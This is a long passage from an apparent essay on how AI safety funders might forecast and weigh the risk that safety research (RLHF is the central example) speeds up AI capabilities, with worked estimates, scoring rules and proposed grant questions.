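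Another possible signal is whether the proposed work would give investors a smooth line they could extend, with a price or a date attached, as the scaling laws and METR's chart did. Checking proposals for this would catch spillovers that come from investment, which the other signals mostly miss. But the idea comes from those two cases, so they can't also count as evidence that it works.

Adversarial robustness had plenty of commercial demand, since carmakers badly want systems that don't make strange mistakes. Hendrycks and Woodside explained that this demand had led to little because the problem was so hard. No model had reached human reliability even on images of handwritten digits, and Tesla had not solved the problem with vast amounts of driving data. Companies would probably have quickly adopted a method that worked. The three quieter areas may therefore have had no spillovers because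 they haven't yet produced much that works. In that case, the signals that separate them from RLHF are partly signs of success, and a funder who avoided every project with those signals would tend to pay for research that achieves little.

### Why the test is weak

Eight cases are too few to show which signals would have predicted the spillovers. If six useless signals each gave a random yes or no for every case, the chance that at least one was right in seven or more cases would be about 19%. Testing combinations of signals makes a chance match more likely, because there are many more combinations than signals. The combination that picks out RLHF is based on only one success.

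The cases are also not typical. People argue about RLHF because it had a large effect, while most safety papers have had none that anyone noticed. Suppose one project in 50 causes a serious spillover, and a signal is present in all of those and in one in five of the others. Among 1,000 projects, the signal would flag the 20 that cause serious spillovers and 196 that don't, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A funder could still use such a signal to decide which proposals deserve a closer look, but not which ones to reject.

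Hindsight also affects the individual entries. RLHF easily gets a "yes" under demand now that companies have earned billions of dollars from chatbots, but in 2020 many well-informed people would have written "no" or "not until models are much better". In a fairer test, people would score short descriptions of old projects without knowing how they turned out. That would be hard to run for RLHF, because almost anyone qualified to judge it has heard of ChatGPT.

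*Project Proposal*, an undated forum post, complained that, as far as its author knew, nobody had thoroughly studied the trade-off between safety and capabilities. The author suspected that researchers were relaxed about this partly because they wanted to carry on with their work, and proposed that one to four people spend up to two years studying it. A study of that size could score a random sample of several hundred safety papers, including forgotten ones, which would test these signals better than further argument about RLHF.

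### Demand makes research easier to replace

Even a perfect measure of commercial demand would leave a problem, because companies that badly want something are more likely to use it if a safety researcher invents it, but also more likely to invent it themselves.

An essay posted in September 2026 sets out the second half of this argument. It describes a hypothetical company that spends money on safety until an extra dollar would earn it more if spent on capabilities. If outsiders then do some of the safety work the company needed, the company can spend less on it, so the total amount of safety work barely changes. The company will probably use most of the money it saves to develop AI faster. The essay describes this as a minor harm, because companies' safety budgets are small. It advises funders to be wary of safety work that a company might produce within a couple of months anyway.

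The essay is mainly about whether such work does any good, but the same reasoning applies to spillovers. The expected speed-up from a piece of research is roughly

p × g × T

where p is the chance that the research works, g is how much it speeds up AI progress while nobody else has an alternative, and T is how long others would take to find one. Demand raises g and lowers T. A method that speeds up progress by 5%, and that others would find in 30 days, gains 1.5 days if it works. A method that speeds up progress by only 0.5% gains the same 1.5 days if others would take 300 days. If doubling the demand doubles g and halves T, demand has no effect on the answer.

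A method that would speed up progress by 5% is dangerous if nobody else would find it for 300 days, because publishing it then brings progress forward by 15 days. This happens when companies don't realise that a method would benefit them. RLHF seems to have been like this before ChatGPT, whereas many groups were already working on the problem that H3 addressed.

The essay's model works less well for cases like RLHF, because a company can't weigh the return on an idea that its staff have dismissed or never considered. But companies may miss such ideas less often now than in 2020. According to the essay, their commercial reasons to invest in safety have become much stronger since a recent incident in which an AI system hacked a company. If so, demand is now better evidence that others will do the work soon, and a signal that identified RLHF in 2020 would produce more false alarms today.

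An outside researcher who publishes a solution gives it to every company at once, whereas a company that solves the problem itself may keep the solution secret. T could be two months for the leading company and a year for its competitors, so publishing work that the leader would soon have done can still speed up the others.

A funder has to measure the demand for a result separately from the effort already going into it. Critch's neglect scores were meant to measure that effort, but for preference learning they reflected the work of advertisers more than that of the few groups doing RLHF.

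## How well anyone forecasts the results and side effects of research

People can predict the results of some experiments quite well, and the average of their guesses is particularly accurate. The evidence that they can pick projects that will succeed is weaker, and there is almost no evidence that they can foresee side effects, which a funder worried about spillovers needs to do.

An experiment's result is what the researchers measure, such as whether a new training method beats an old one. A project succeeds if it produces something other people find useful, and its side effects are the changes it causes elsewhere. Forecasters improve by learning whether their forecasts were right. They may learn an experiment's result within weeks, but a project's influence takes years to show, and nobody ever observes a side effect in full.

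### Results of experiments

Some of the best evidence comes from economics. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment in which people scored points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. The experts predicted the average score under 15 kinds of payment or encouragement. The average of their forecasts was close to the real results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

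Averaging works so well because of a simple identity:

(average forecast − truth)² = average of (forecast − truth)² − average of (forecast − average forecast)²

Suppose two people forecast 40 and 80, and the truth is 65. Their squared errors are 625 and 225, which average 425. Each forecast is 20 away from the average forecast of 60, so their average squared distance from it is 400. Subtracting 400 from 425 leaves 25, the squared error of the average forecast. Averaging removes the part of the error that comes from disagreement between forecasters, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

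Forecasters' citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments were all unrelated to their accuracy. Experts predicted the scores better than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the treatments, which is mostly what a funder choosing between projects needs to do. DellaVigna and Pope used signs such as effort and confidence to select a group of non-experts who beat the experts on other predictions. The forecasters had not expected any of these results.

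Economists have long studied how pay affects effort, so this was a fairly favorable test. AI researchers did much worse on a question closer to their own work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which method had won on more benchmarks. They gave 45 pairs to 25 specialists in language models, with five specialists on each of five topics. The specialists had written 19 papers each on average and spent about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than tossing a coin. If each specialist had been right 60% of the time and made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right 68% of the time.

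Two other figures from the study are less encouraging than they look. The specialists agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's answer counts toward the majority. Using only the best specialist on each topic raised accuracy to 60%. However, Wen and colleagues picked the best specialists using their answers to the same 45 pairs, and the best of five coin-tossers would average about 69% on nine pairs.

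A language model did better, but only with training. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% at first. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it scored 77% on 1,585 new ones. Every test pair included an idea published after the model's original training data ended, so the answer couldn't have been in that data. On the specialists' 45 pairs it got 29 right, which random guessing would match or beat about 4% of the time. The evidence that the model learned something is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats people, which comes from those 45 pairs.

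The untrained models may also have been better than their scores indicate. A model got credit only if it answered correctly both times when shown the two ideas in each order, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on many past comparisons could match or beat the leading general models. It didn't establish whether such predictions help researchers choose what to work on. Both studies also relied on methods that had appeared in papers or public rankings, while many ideas fail before anyone writes them up.

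A cleaner test would use unpublished results, which models can't have read. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes such a test, in which OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven biologists and asked models how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. With only 21 results, however, someone guessing by coin toss would get 13 or more right about 19% of the time.

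Models do much better when they can see each result before choosing the next experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a separate coding agent to run the experiments they designed. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing power (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, models' skill has doubled every three months since December 2025, but by their final scores it has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent change in the trend. A researcher can drop a bad experiment the next day, whereas a funder has usually committed the money before there are any results.

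### Success of projects

Experienced AI safety researchers barely agree on which proposals are good. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten of them scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each research question, four researchers scored three proposals on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. Afterwards, researchers from different pairs agreed 49% of the time.

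The discussions did make the researchers' confidence more informative. When a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, people outside it agreed 68% of the time, compared with 59% when a researcher was strongly confident beforehand. But these judgements made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues turned the clearest cases into a benchmark of 92 pairs by also requiring the two scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time.

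Fable 5, the best AI model tested, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, only narrowly above chance. None of the other leading models tested did clearly better than chance. Nobody has carried out the proposals, though, so a model that disagrees with the researchers may sometimes be right.

Some tests compare predictions with what researchers did next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the research literature as of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on the concrete approaches. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. Popular research directions don't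 necessarily succeed, but they are the easiest thing to predict, as they were for the people who wrote about preference learning before ChatGPT.

The largest body of evidence on picking successful projects comes from medical research. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared expert reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded since 1980 with what the grants later produced. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents, even after adjusting for the applicants' earlier records and institutions.

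A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They looked at the 102,740 grants whose applications ranked in the top 20% and found that the scores hardly distinguished productive grants from the others. They argued that this range matters most because the NIH often funds only about 10% of applications.

Both findings can be true because grants vary so much in how many citations they earn. Suppose the logarithm of a grant's citations follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that a grant one standard deviation above the median earns 2.7 times as many citations as the median grant. If two grants' scores are one standard deviation apart and their expected citations differ by 15%, the better-scored grant will earn more citations only about 55% of the time. An agency that makes thousands of awards gains a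 lot from that advantage, but a funder choosing among a dozen proposals would hardly notice it.

Neither study could show whether reviewers were right to reject applications, because both covered only funded grants. Both also measured success by output, but an AI safety funder would count a heavily cited paper as a failure if most of those citing it used it to make models more capable.

Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions while investigating grants and had scored 743 of them, according to Javier Prieto's 2022 report, *How accurate are our predictions?* A typical prediction might give a 70% chance that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. The staff were fairly well calibrated but were overconfident when they gave chances above 90%.

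The staff's Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could get 0.217 by giving every event a chance of either 68% or 32%. So the staff knew something, but usually not enough to be both confident and right. Some of the predictions may also have been fairly easy, since about half covered two years or less.

This is still the most useful record for a funder to copy, because the predictions were dated, came from people deciding what to fund, and included failures. But predicting whether a grantee will finish a project on time is very different from predicting what a competitor will do with the results.

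### Side effects

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, good and bad. This was close to an experiment on forecasting side effects, because it produced about 1,900 dated statements from people who knew the research well. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied a sample of the statements, which covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and found that authors varied in how specific and how certain they were. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues later collected all the statements and examined how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. Neither team checked whether the predictions had come true. The conference replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021.

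One of the 2020 papers, by Stiennon and colleagues, used RLHF to train models to write summaries. They wrote that their techniques could apply to any task where people can judge a model's output, so the implications were broad. They also warned that people could use the techniques to train models to manipulate others or produce hurtful text. They had been explicitly instructed to think about consequences, and two years before ChatGPT they gave a good account of how widely the method could spread. But they didn't mention that RLHF might attract investment or speed up AI, the side effect that people in AI safety now argue about most.

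Researchers may foresee few side effects partly because they spend little time looking for them. In a 2023 study, Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers, who generally thought unintended consequences were important but rarely considered them. They had no set procedure for doing so, and academic careers reward quick publication. These findings don't show how well researchers would do with more time and a reason to try.

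In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could reverse once they learned more, rather than try harder to forecast.

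RLHF partly fits this argument. In 2019 the few teams working on it could have kept their results private, and by the end of 2023 anyone could download software for it. But Critch's warning came in 2020, so for a time people knew something and could still have acted on it. Collingridge's remedy is also hard to apply to research, because nobody can take back a published idea.

Retrospective studies don't settle the size of an effect either. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which traced 20 weapons systems back to about 700 earlier advances. It classed 91% of these as technology and 9% as science, and only 0.3% came from science done with no practical purpose in mind. The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of basic science, then paid for TRACES, a study published in 1968 that traced five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive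 pill, to 341 key events. It concluded that 70% of these came from research with no particular application in view.

The two studies differed mainly in the period they covered. Project Hindsight went back roughly 20 years and TRACES about 50, and basic research in the TRACES cases peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Both periods would be too short for RLHF, whose central formula dates from 1952, 70 years before ChatGPT. Each study reached a conclusion that suited the organisation paying for it. Because both started from successful innovations, neither could show how often research leads to nothing, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate the chance that the next project will have a large effect.

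AI systems might eventually help forecast the results of research. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else happens first, than on ordinary ones.

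Forecasting a spillover is even harder, because the forecast has to be causal. Suppose safety researchers have an 80% chance of publishing a training method during a boom in AI investment and a 20% chance otherwise, and booms happen half the time. The table gives the chance of rapid AI progress in each case, using invented numbers.

| | Method published | Method not published |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 70% | 68% |
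| No boom | 30% | 28% |

If we know only that researchers published the method, the chance of a boom is 80%, and the chance of rapid progress is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%. If they didn't publish it, the chance of rapid progress is 0.2 × 68% + 0.8 × 28%, or 36%. Someone who answered only the conditional question would find a gap of 26 percentage points, although publishing the method raises the chance of rapid progress by only two.

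A forecaster can avoid this mistake by comparing cases that differ only in whether researchers published the method, and weighting those cases by how likely each is. Ten yes-or-no background factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person about but not too many for an AI system. At least one company already does something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with the history of AI.

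### Forecasts of AI progress

A forecast of a capabilities spillover also depends on how fast AI will advance anyway, which most forecasters have underestimated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In 2025, Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

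In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had that summer put the chance of this happening during the year at 5%.

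Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted extremely fast progress, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its numerical measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Forecasters were mostly right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP and employment. But averaging forecasts can't correct an error when experts, superforecasters and the public all lean the same way.

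Forecasters who underestimate AI progress could be either underestimating or overestimating spillovers. They may be underestimating how much each new method or extra dollar speeds up progress, which would make their estimates of spillovers too small. They may also be underestimating how quickly other researchers find the same methods, which would make their estimates too large. For example, if a funder expects rivals to take two years to find a method and they take one, the funder's estimate of the speed-up is twice what it should be. Todd's comparison doesn't show which of these mistakes is larger.

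Estimates in dollars are more likely to be too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Someone who correctly predicted in 2020 that RLHF would help sell chatbots would probably still have badly underestimated the sales.

Bringing AI progress forward by a week also adds more to capabilities when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every seven months, as METR first measured, bringing progress forward by two weeks makes those tasks about 5% longer on any given date. If it doubles every three and a half months, the same two weeks make them about 10% longer. A funder who had forecast the right number of days could still have been wrong by a factor of two about the gain in capability.

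## How a funder could forecast spillovers before making a grant

A funder can split the number of days by which a grant speeds up AI progress into parts that people can estimate. It will never observe the total, but it can tie some of the parts to events that someone can check later, and see whether any plausible total would change its decision. No funder seems to have published results from doing this for spillovers, but the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, has tried something similar in the life sciences.

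*Predicting Progress* (Wu 2024) describes the trial, run on the forecasting platform Metaculus in fall 2023. Nineteen specialists each reviewed one of five research proposals, assuming it would receive $50 million over five years. Each proposal had two milestones. Without seeing one another's answers, reviewers estimated each milestone's chance of success, then its scientific and social impact if it succeeded. Leaving aside complaints that the proposals were very short, two thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing, though some felt they were guessing. The trial had no control group, and most of the forecasts can't be scored until the early 2030s, so it shows that reviewers can make such forecasts but not whether the forecasts are accurate.

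Grant reviewers already make implicit predictions. Good Science Project's *Why Peer Review Should Be More Like* complains that science agencies ask for a rating instead of a probability. A rating, such as a number from 1 to 9, can't later be marked right or wrong.

### Writing questions that someone can settle

An idea can matter far more than the project that tests it, as with the Visible Thoughts Project. Reviewers should therefore forecast the effect of the project rather than that of the idea, and three questions cover most of that forecast.

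| Part | Question for reviewers | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Within three years, will one of five named AI developers report using this method, or one adapted from it, in a released model? | Staff read the developers' technical reports |
| Size | If so, how many days of AI progress will a panel say the method gained, supposing nobody else would have found it soon? | Three outside researchers give estimates in year six |
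| Replaceability | Will a group with no access to the project publish the same method within a year? | Staff check the dates of papers |

The wording of the questions matters. In the life-science trial, some reviewers noticed that researchers could technically reach a milestone without achieving much. One milestone was to screen tens of thousands of genes and publish "promising new interactions", and a reviewer suggested splitting it into five steps that could be checked separately. The occurrence question has a similar loophole if a passing citation counts as use, so it should require the developer to say that it used the method.

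Three years may also be too short, so it makes sense to ask about five years as well. A three-year question about the 2017 paper on preference learning would have resolved as "no", but a five-year question would have resolved as "yes" because of InstructGPT. A question may also resolve as "no" only because a company didn't disclose its methods. Including a few developers that publish their designs in detail reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

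The panel makes it possible to score forecasts of a quantity that nobody can measure. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* proposes that, for grantmaking in general, forecasters predict what evaluators will say about a project some years after it is funded. Reviewers in the life-science trial likewise predicted the impact scores that a panel would give in 2032. But forecasters then get credit for agreeing with the panel, which may share their errors. The panel will also know how things turned out, so hindsight bias can affect its estimates.

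Replaceability is hard to check once a grantee has published, because later groups may have read the paper. Rejected proposals are more informative. If other people published the proposed method within a year for 12 of 20 rejected proposals, that suggests replaceability of about 60% for similar work. Staff would have to exclude applicants who found funding elsewhere.

### Starting from a base rate

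Before looking at a proposal's details, reviewers need to know how often similar grants have caused spillovers. Nobody has published that figure, but a funder could estimate it by checking whether each grant in a random sample of its past grants caused one. Finding none would not prove that the rate is zero, because if 1.5% of grants caused spillovers, a sample of 200 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

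A funder can get a rough ceiling on the average grant's effect by dividing the likely total speed-up from safety research by the number of grants. Christiano put that total at less than 1%, or about 37 days in a decade. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supported small AI safety projects in recent years, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Even if those grants had funded all safety research, 37 days would come to about an hour per grant. Habryka's higher estimates for RLHF might raise this to two or three hours. A reviewer would need a very good reason to expect an ordinary grant to speed up AI by a week.

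Reviewers can then adjust for the signals that distinguished RLHF: commercial demand, a method that works on any task, and authors at an AI company. The adjustment should be modest, since most projects with one of these signals will probably still cause no spillover.

To forecast the size of a spillover, a reviewer could first estimate what a capabilities project with the same budget would achieve. One evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that research aimed at a practical goal is about ten times as effective as research that only happens to be related to it. The reviewer could therefore take a tenth of the capabilities project's effect as a starting estimate, and raise it if the method removes an obstacle that companies care about.

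### Collecting the estimates

The funder should consult both safety and capabilities researchers. Safety researchers are better placed to judge whether the project will work. Capabilities researchers who build AI products know what is stopping companies from selling more, and they may know whether other groups are trying the same thing. But they may be tempted to use the idea.

A funder could tell forecasters who work at AI companies what the method does without explaining how it works. That would probably make their forecasts worse, since the main complaint in the life-science trial was that proposals gave too little detail about methods. Academics and former company employees may be a better choice, because they can read the full proposal with less temptation to use it.

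Four to six people is a practical number. They should answer alone, explain their reasoning, read one another's explanations and then answer again. Explanations were crucial in the life-science trial. One proposal's first milestone was a tool for recording from every neuron in a worm, and its second was a model that predicted what those neurons would do. A reviewer gave the second milestone a lower scientific impact score, apparently without counting the value of the tool it depended on. Wu recommends stating whether a later outcome includes the earlier ones. For spillovers, this means treating a moderate speed-up and a very large one as separate outcomes, so that nobody counts the same days twice.

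The trial rated impact on a scale from 1 to 10, with each extra point meaning twice the impact. A doubling scale suits spillovers too, since a few are probably far larger than the rest, but the funder has to convert the scores to days before averaging them. If one reviewer expects a speed-up of 1 day and another expects 64, the average is 32.5 days, but the midpoint on a doubling scale is only 8. Using the midpoint would hide most of the second reviewer's concern, which may be what the funder most needs to know.

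### A worked example

Suppose a university group wants to train AI agents to report their own mistakes. All the numbers here are invented. The reviewers think there is a 10% chance that AI companies will adopt the method and that it will speed up progress by seven days if nobody else would have found it soon. They put replaceability at 70%, meaning a 70% chance that others would have found it so quickly that the grant gains nothing. The expected speed-up is

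0.1 × 7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21 days

The reviewers also see a further 1% chance that the method turns out to be what companies needed to sell agents for unsupervised work, which would speed up progress by 60 days. With the same replaceability, this adds

0.01 × 60 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18 days

The total is 0.39 days, or about nine hours. An outcome that the reviewers consider only 1% likely nearly doubles the estimate. This rare outcome should also have its own replaceability figure, because the largest gains may come from ideas that companies have overlooked, as they seem to have overlooked RLHF. If that figure were only 30%, the outcome would add 0.42 days instead of 0.18.

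A speedup of 0.39 days, or about nine hours, is large compared with an average of about an hour. If each of the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants had sped up capabilities by that much, the total would be almost eleven months, which is more than even RLHF's critics claim. A funder that gets figures like this for most of its grants should suspect its reviewers of exaggerating.

### Weighing the speed-up against the safety benefit

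The funder can measure the safety benefit in days too, as the time by which the project would bring forward the whole field's safety work. Suppose the project has a 30% chance of gaining ten days, and a 50% chance that others would soon do the safety part anyway. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 × 0.5, or 1.5 days. The net value is then

S − kC

where S is the safety benefit, C is the speed-up in capabilities, and k is the number of days of safety work that would make up for powerful AI arriving one day sooner. If the only cost of losing a day is a day's safety research, k is 1. It is higher if the last days before powerful AI are unusually valuable, perhaps because researchers will then have better models to study, or if governments also need the time.

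Besides funding the project openly or declining it, the funder could fund it on condition that the results are published in stages, or redirect it, for example to measure how often agents hide their mistakes instead of training them not to. Suppose staged publication keeps 80% of the safety benefit and a third of the speed-up, while the redirected project provides 60% of the benefit and almost no speed-up.

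| Choice | S (days) | C (days) | Net value if k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund openly | 1.5 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.72 | −0.45 | −14.1 |
| Fund with staged publication | 1.2 | 0.13 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.55 | −4.0 |
| Redirect | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.75 | −0.3 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Open funding is the best choice if k is below about 1.15, staged publication if it is between there and 3, redirection if it is between 3 and 30, and declining if it is above 30. People who disagree about k can therefore still agree to redirect this project, as long as their estimates all fall between 3 and 30.

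A funder shouldn't value declining a grant at zero, because both the money and the applicant will go elsewhere. The money can fund another project, which counts in favour of declining, but the applicant's alternative matters too. The same evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund knew of people interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted a job close to safety and those were the jobs available. The evaluator suspected that many good applicants would be more likely to join a leading AI company if they didn't get a grant. Declining a project to avoid nine hours of spillover could therefore cause more spillover than it prevents.

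### Staged publication

Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 essay on interpretability ranks ways of sharing a result by how many people they reach. A researcher can send a private document to a few trusted colleagues, post on a forum for AI safety researchers, release a preprint or submit a paper to a conference. The researcher can easily widen the audience later but can almost never narrow it again. The steps aren't perfectly separate, since a forum post can go viral.

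A funder can write a second forecast into the grant agreement. The grantee first shows the results to a handful of named people, and the reviewers answer the forecasting questions again. By then they know whether the method raises scores on general tests and how large a model it works on. If their estimate of the spillover has fallen, the grantee publishes normally. The agreement should also set a date after which the grantee can publish unless the funder gives a reason for waiting. Otherwise, a busy funder could suppress harmless work by failing to respond.

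Even temporary secrecy has drawbacks. Other researchers can't find mistakes in the work or build on it, and people early in their careers need publications to get jobs.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) set out a much stricter default, under which most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic concepts such as optimisation, and thought it very difficult to predict which other ideas the resulting insights might lead to. It expected to need caution and "potentially very long delays", because the consequences of an insight might take five or ten years to appear.

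MIRI said its work might turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the largest possible error in a calculation. It makes computers more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing that kind of idea carries little risk. Probability theory was central to how people discovered modern machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea it would find.

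That argument for delay is reasonable when a funder can forecast almost nothing about how the work will be used. It is weaker for most safety grants, which pay for a particular method or experiment whose likely users a reviewer can name. MIRI also accepted that the worry matters less if powerful AI is coming soon, because a theoretical insight would then have little time to influence how people build it. AI has advanced much faster since 2018 than most forecasters expected, so ten-year delays are harder to justify now.

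### Keeping score

The funder should record each forecast, the reasons for it and the decision, and then check the answers on dates set in advance. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a reviewer gives three events chances of 10%, 30% and 80%, and only the last one happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.047. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

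A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating their true belief rather than exaggerating. But almost everyone scores well on rare events. If AI companies adopt methods from 2 grants in 100, a reviewer who says 0% every time scores 0.02. A far more useful reviewer might give a 20% chance to ten grants, including the two whose methods are adopted, and 0% to the rest, yet score only slightly better, at 0.016. The funder should therefore compare reviewers with someone who always gives the base rate, rather than with a coin toss.

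The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores 0.980 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998. A logarithmic score, calculated like a language model's loss, gives them 4.6 and 6.9. Since the rare outcome can account for half of the estimate, the funder should use both scores.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, scoring also shows whether reviewers consistently overestimate or underestimate proposals' value and chance of success. A funder could correct for that bias in later rounds even if its reviewers never improved.

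### What funders do now

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) comes closest to keeping such records. It reports that its grantmakers often assign probabilities to the outcomes of grants to test and refine their judgement. Adding a question about who else will use the work would take little extra work.

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research across 21 areas. Applicants first sent 300 words, and those who got further described their research plans, organisation, timeline and budget. Some of the areas were close to capabilities work. One was finding ways to train a model that is very weak when it answers immediately but much stronger when it reasons at length in words. That could make models easier to monitor, but companies were also selling stronger reasoning. They were already training reasoning models,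 so a forecaster would probably have given this area a large possible effect on capabilities and very high replaceability.

When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, it used a rule instead of a forecast. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* reports that the programme excluded proposals that improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics". The rule is easy to apply and would exclude a proposal to make a model safer just by making it more accurate. But it doesn't exclude everything with a large spillover. RLHF could have qualified, since it at first lowered several of GPT-3's standard scores. The rule also allows research that explains how models work, even if the explanation is more useful for building models than for making them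 safer.

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on its evaluators' judgement. One evaluator said in a 2023 online discussion that they were all well aware of the risk of speeding up AI, and that the fund was probably more careful about it than other large funders with similar aims. The evaluator also admitted that the fund hadn't tracked harmful grants well enough to list its ten worst, though it was working on this. Without better tracking, nobody can calculate a base rate for harmful grants or tell whether the evaluators' caution helped.

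The fund is now closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's head explains that he and the other managers have better uses for their time, that many other funders now support the same kind of work, and that unusual grants had become legally awkward. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Habryka. Evaluators on the platform rank projects by priority, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and how closely. A ranking combines a project's benefits and side effects in one number, so nobody can later check what an evaluator believed about spillovers. Asking evaluators to record that belief separately would fix this without changing how the platform distributes money.

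Another $0.9 million or so will go to the new Transformative AI Fund, which will mostly make grants below $150,000. The fund promised in its launch post to report quarterly on what it funds and why, but the post does not mention spillovers. The fund is still designing its application forms, so it could easily add the three questions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a fund for alignment research in 2025 with partners that include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. These partners know better than any outside reviewer whether AI companies already have a method. They also stand to profit from it, so the institute shouldn't rely on their answers alone.

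### Years until resolution

A funder may wait three to six years to learn whether a forecast was right, and by then its staff and the AI industry may have changed a lot. Questions that resolve sooner can help, such as whether a capabilities paper will build on the work within a year or whether another group will publish first. Reviewers could also practise on descriptions of forgotten projects whose results the funder knows but they don't.

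The small number of grants is a bigger problem than the wait. Suppose reviewers give each of 30 projects a 10% chance of a spillover. If they are right, there will be no spillovers about 4% of the time, and if the true chance is 5%, there will be none about 21% of the time. Thirty grants are too few to show reliably whether the reviewers are wrong by a factor of two, but a couple of hundred would be enough. No single funder could check forecasts of 1% this way, so funders would have to pool their records.

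### Questions that advertise the idea

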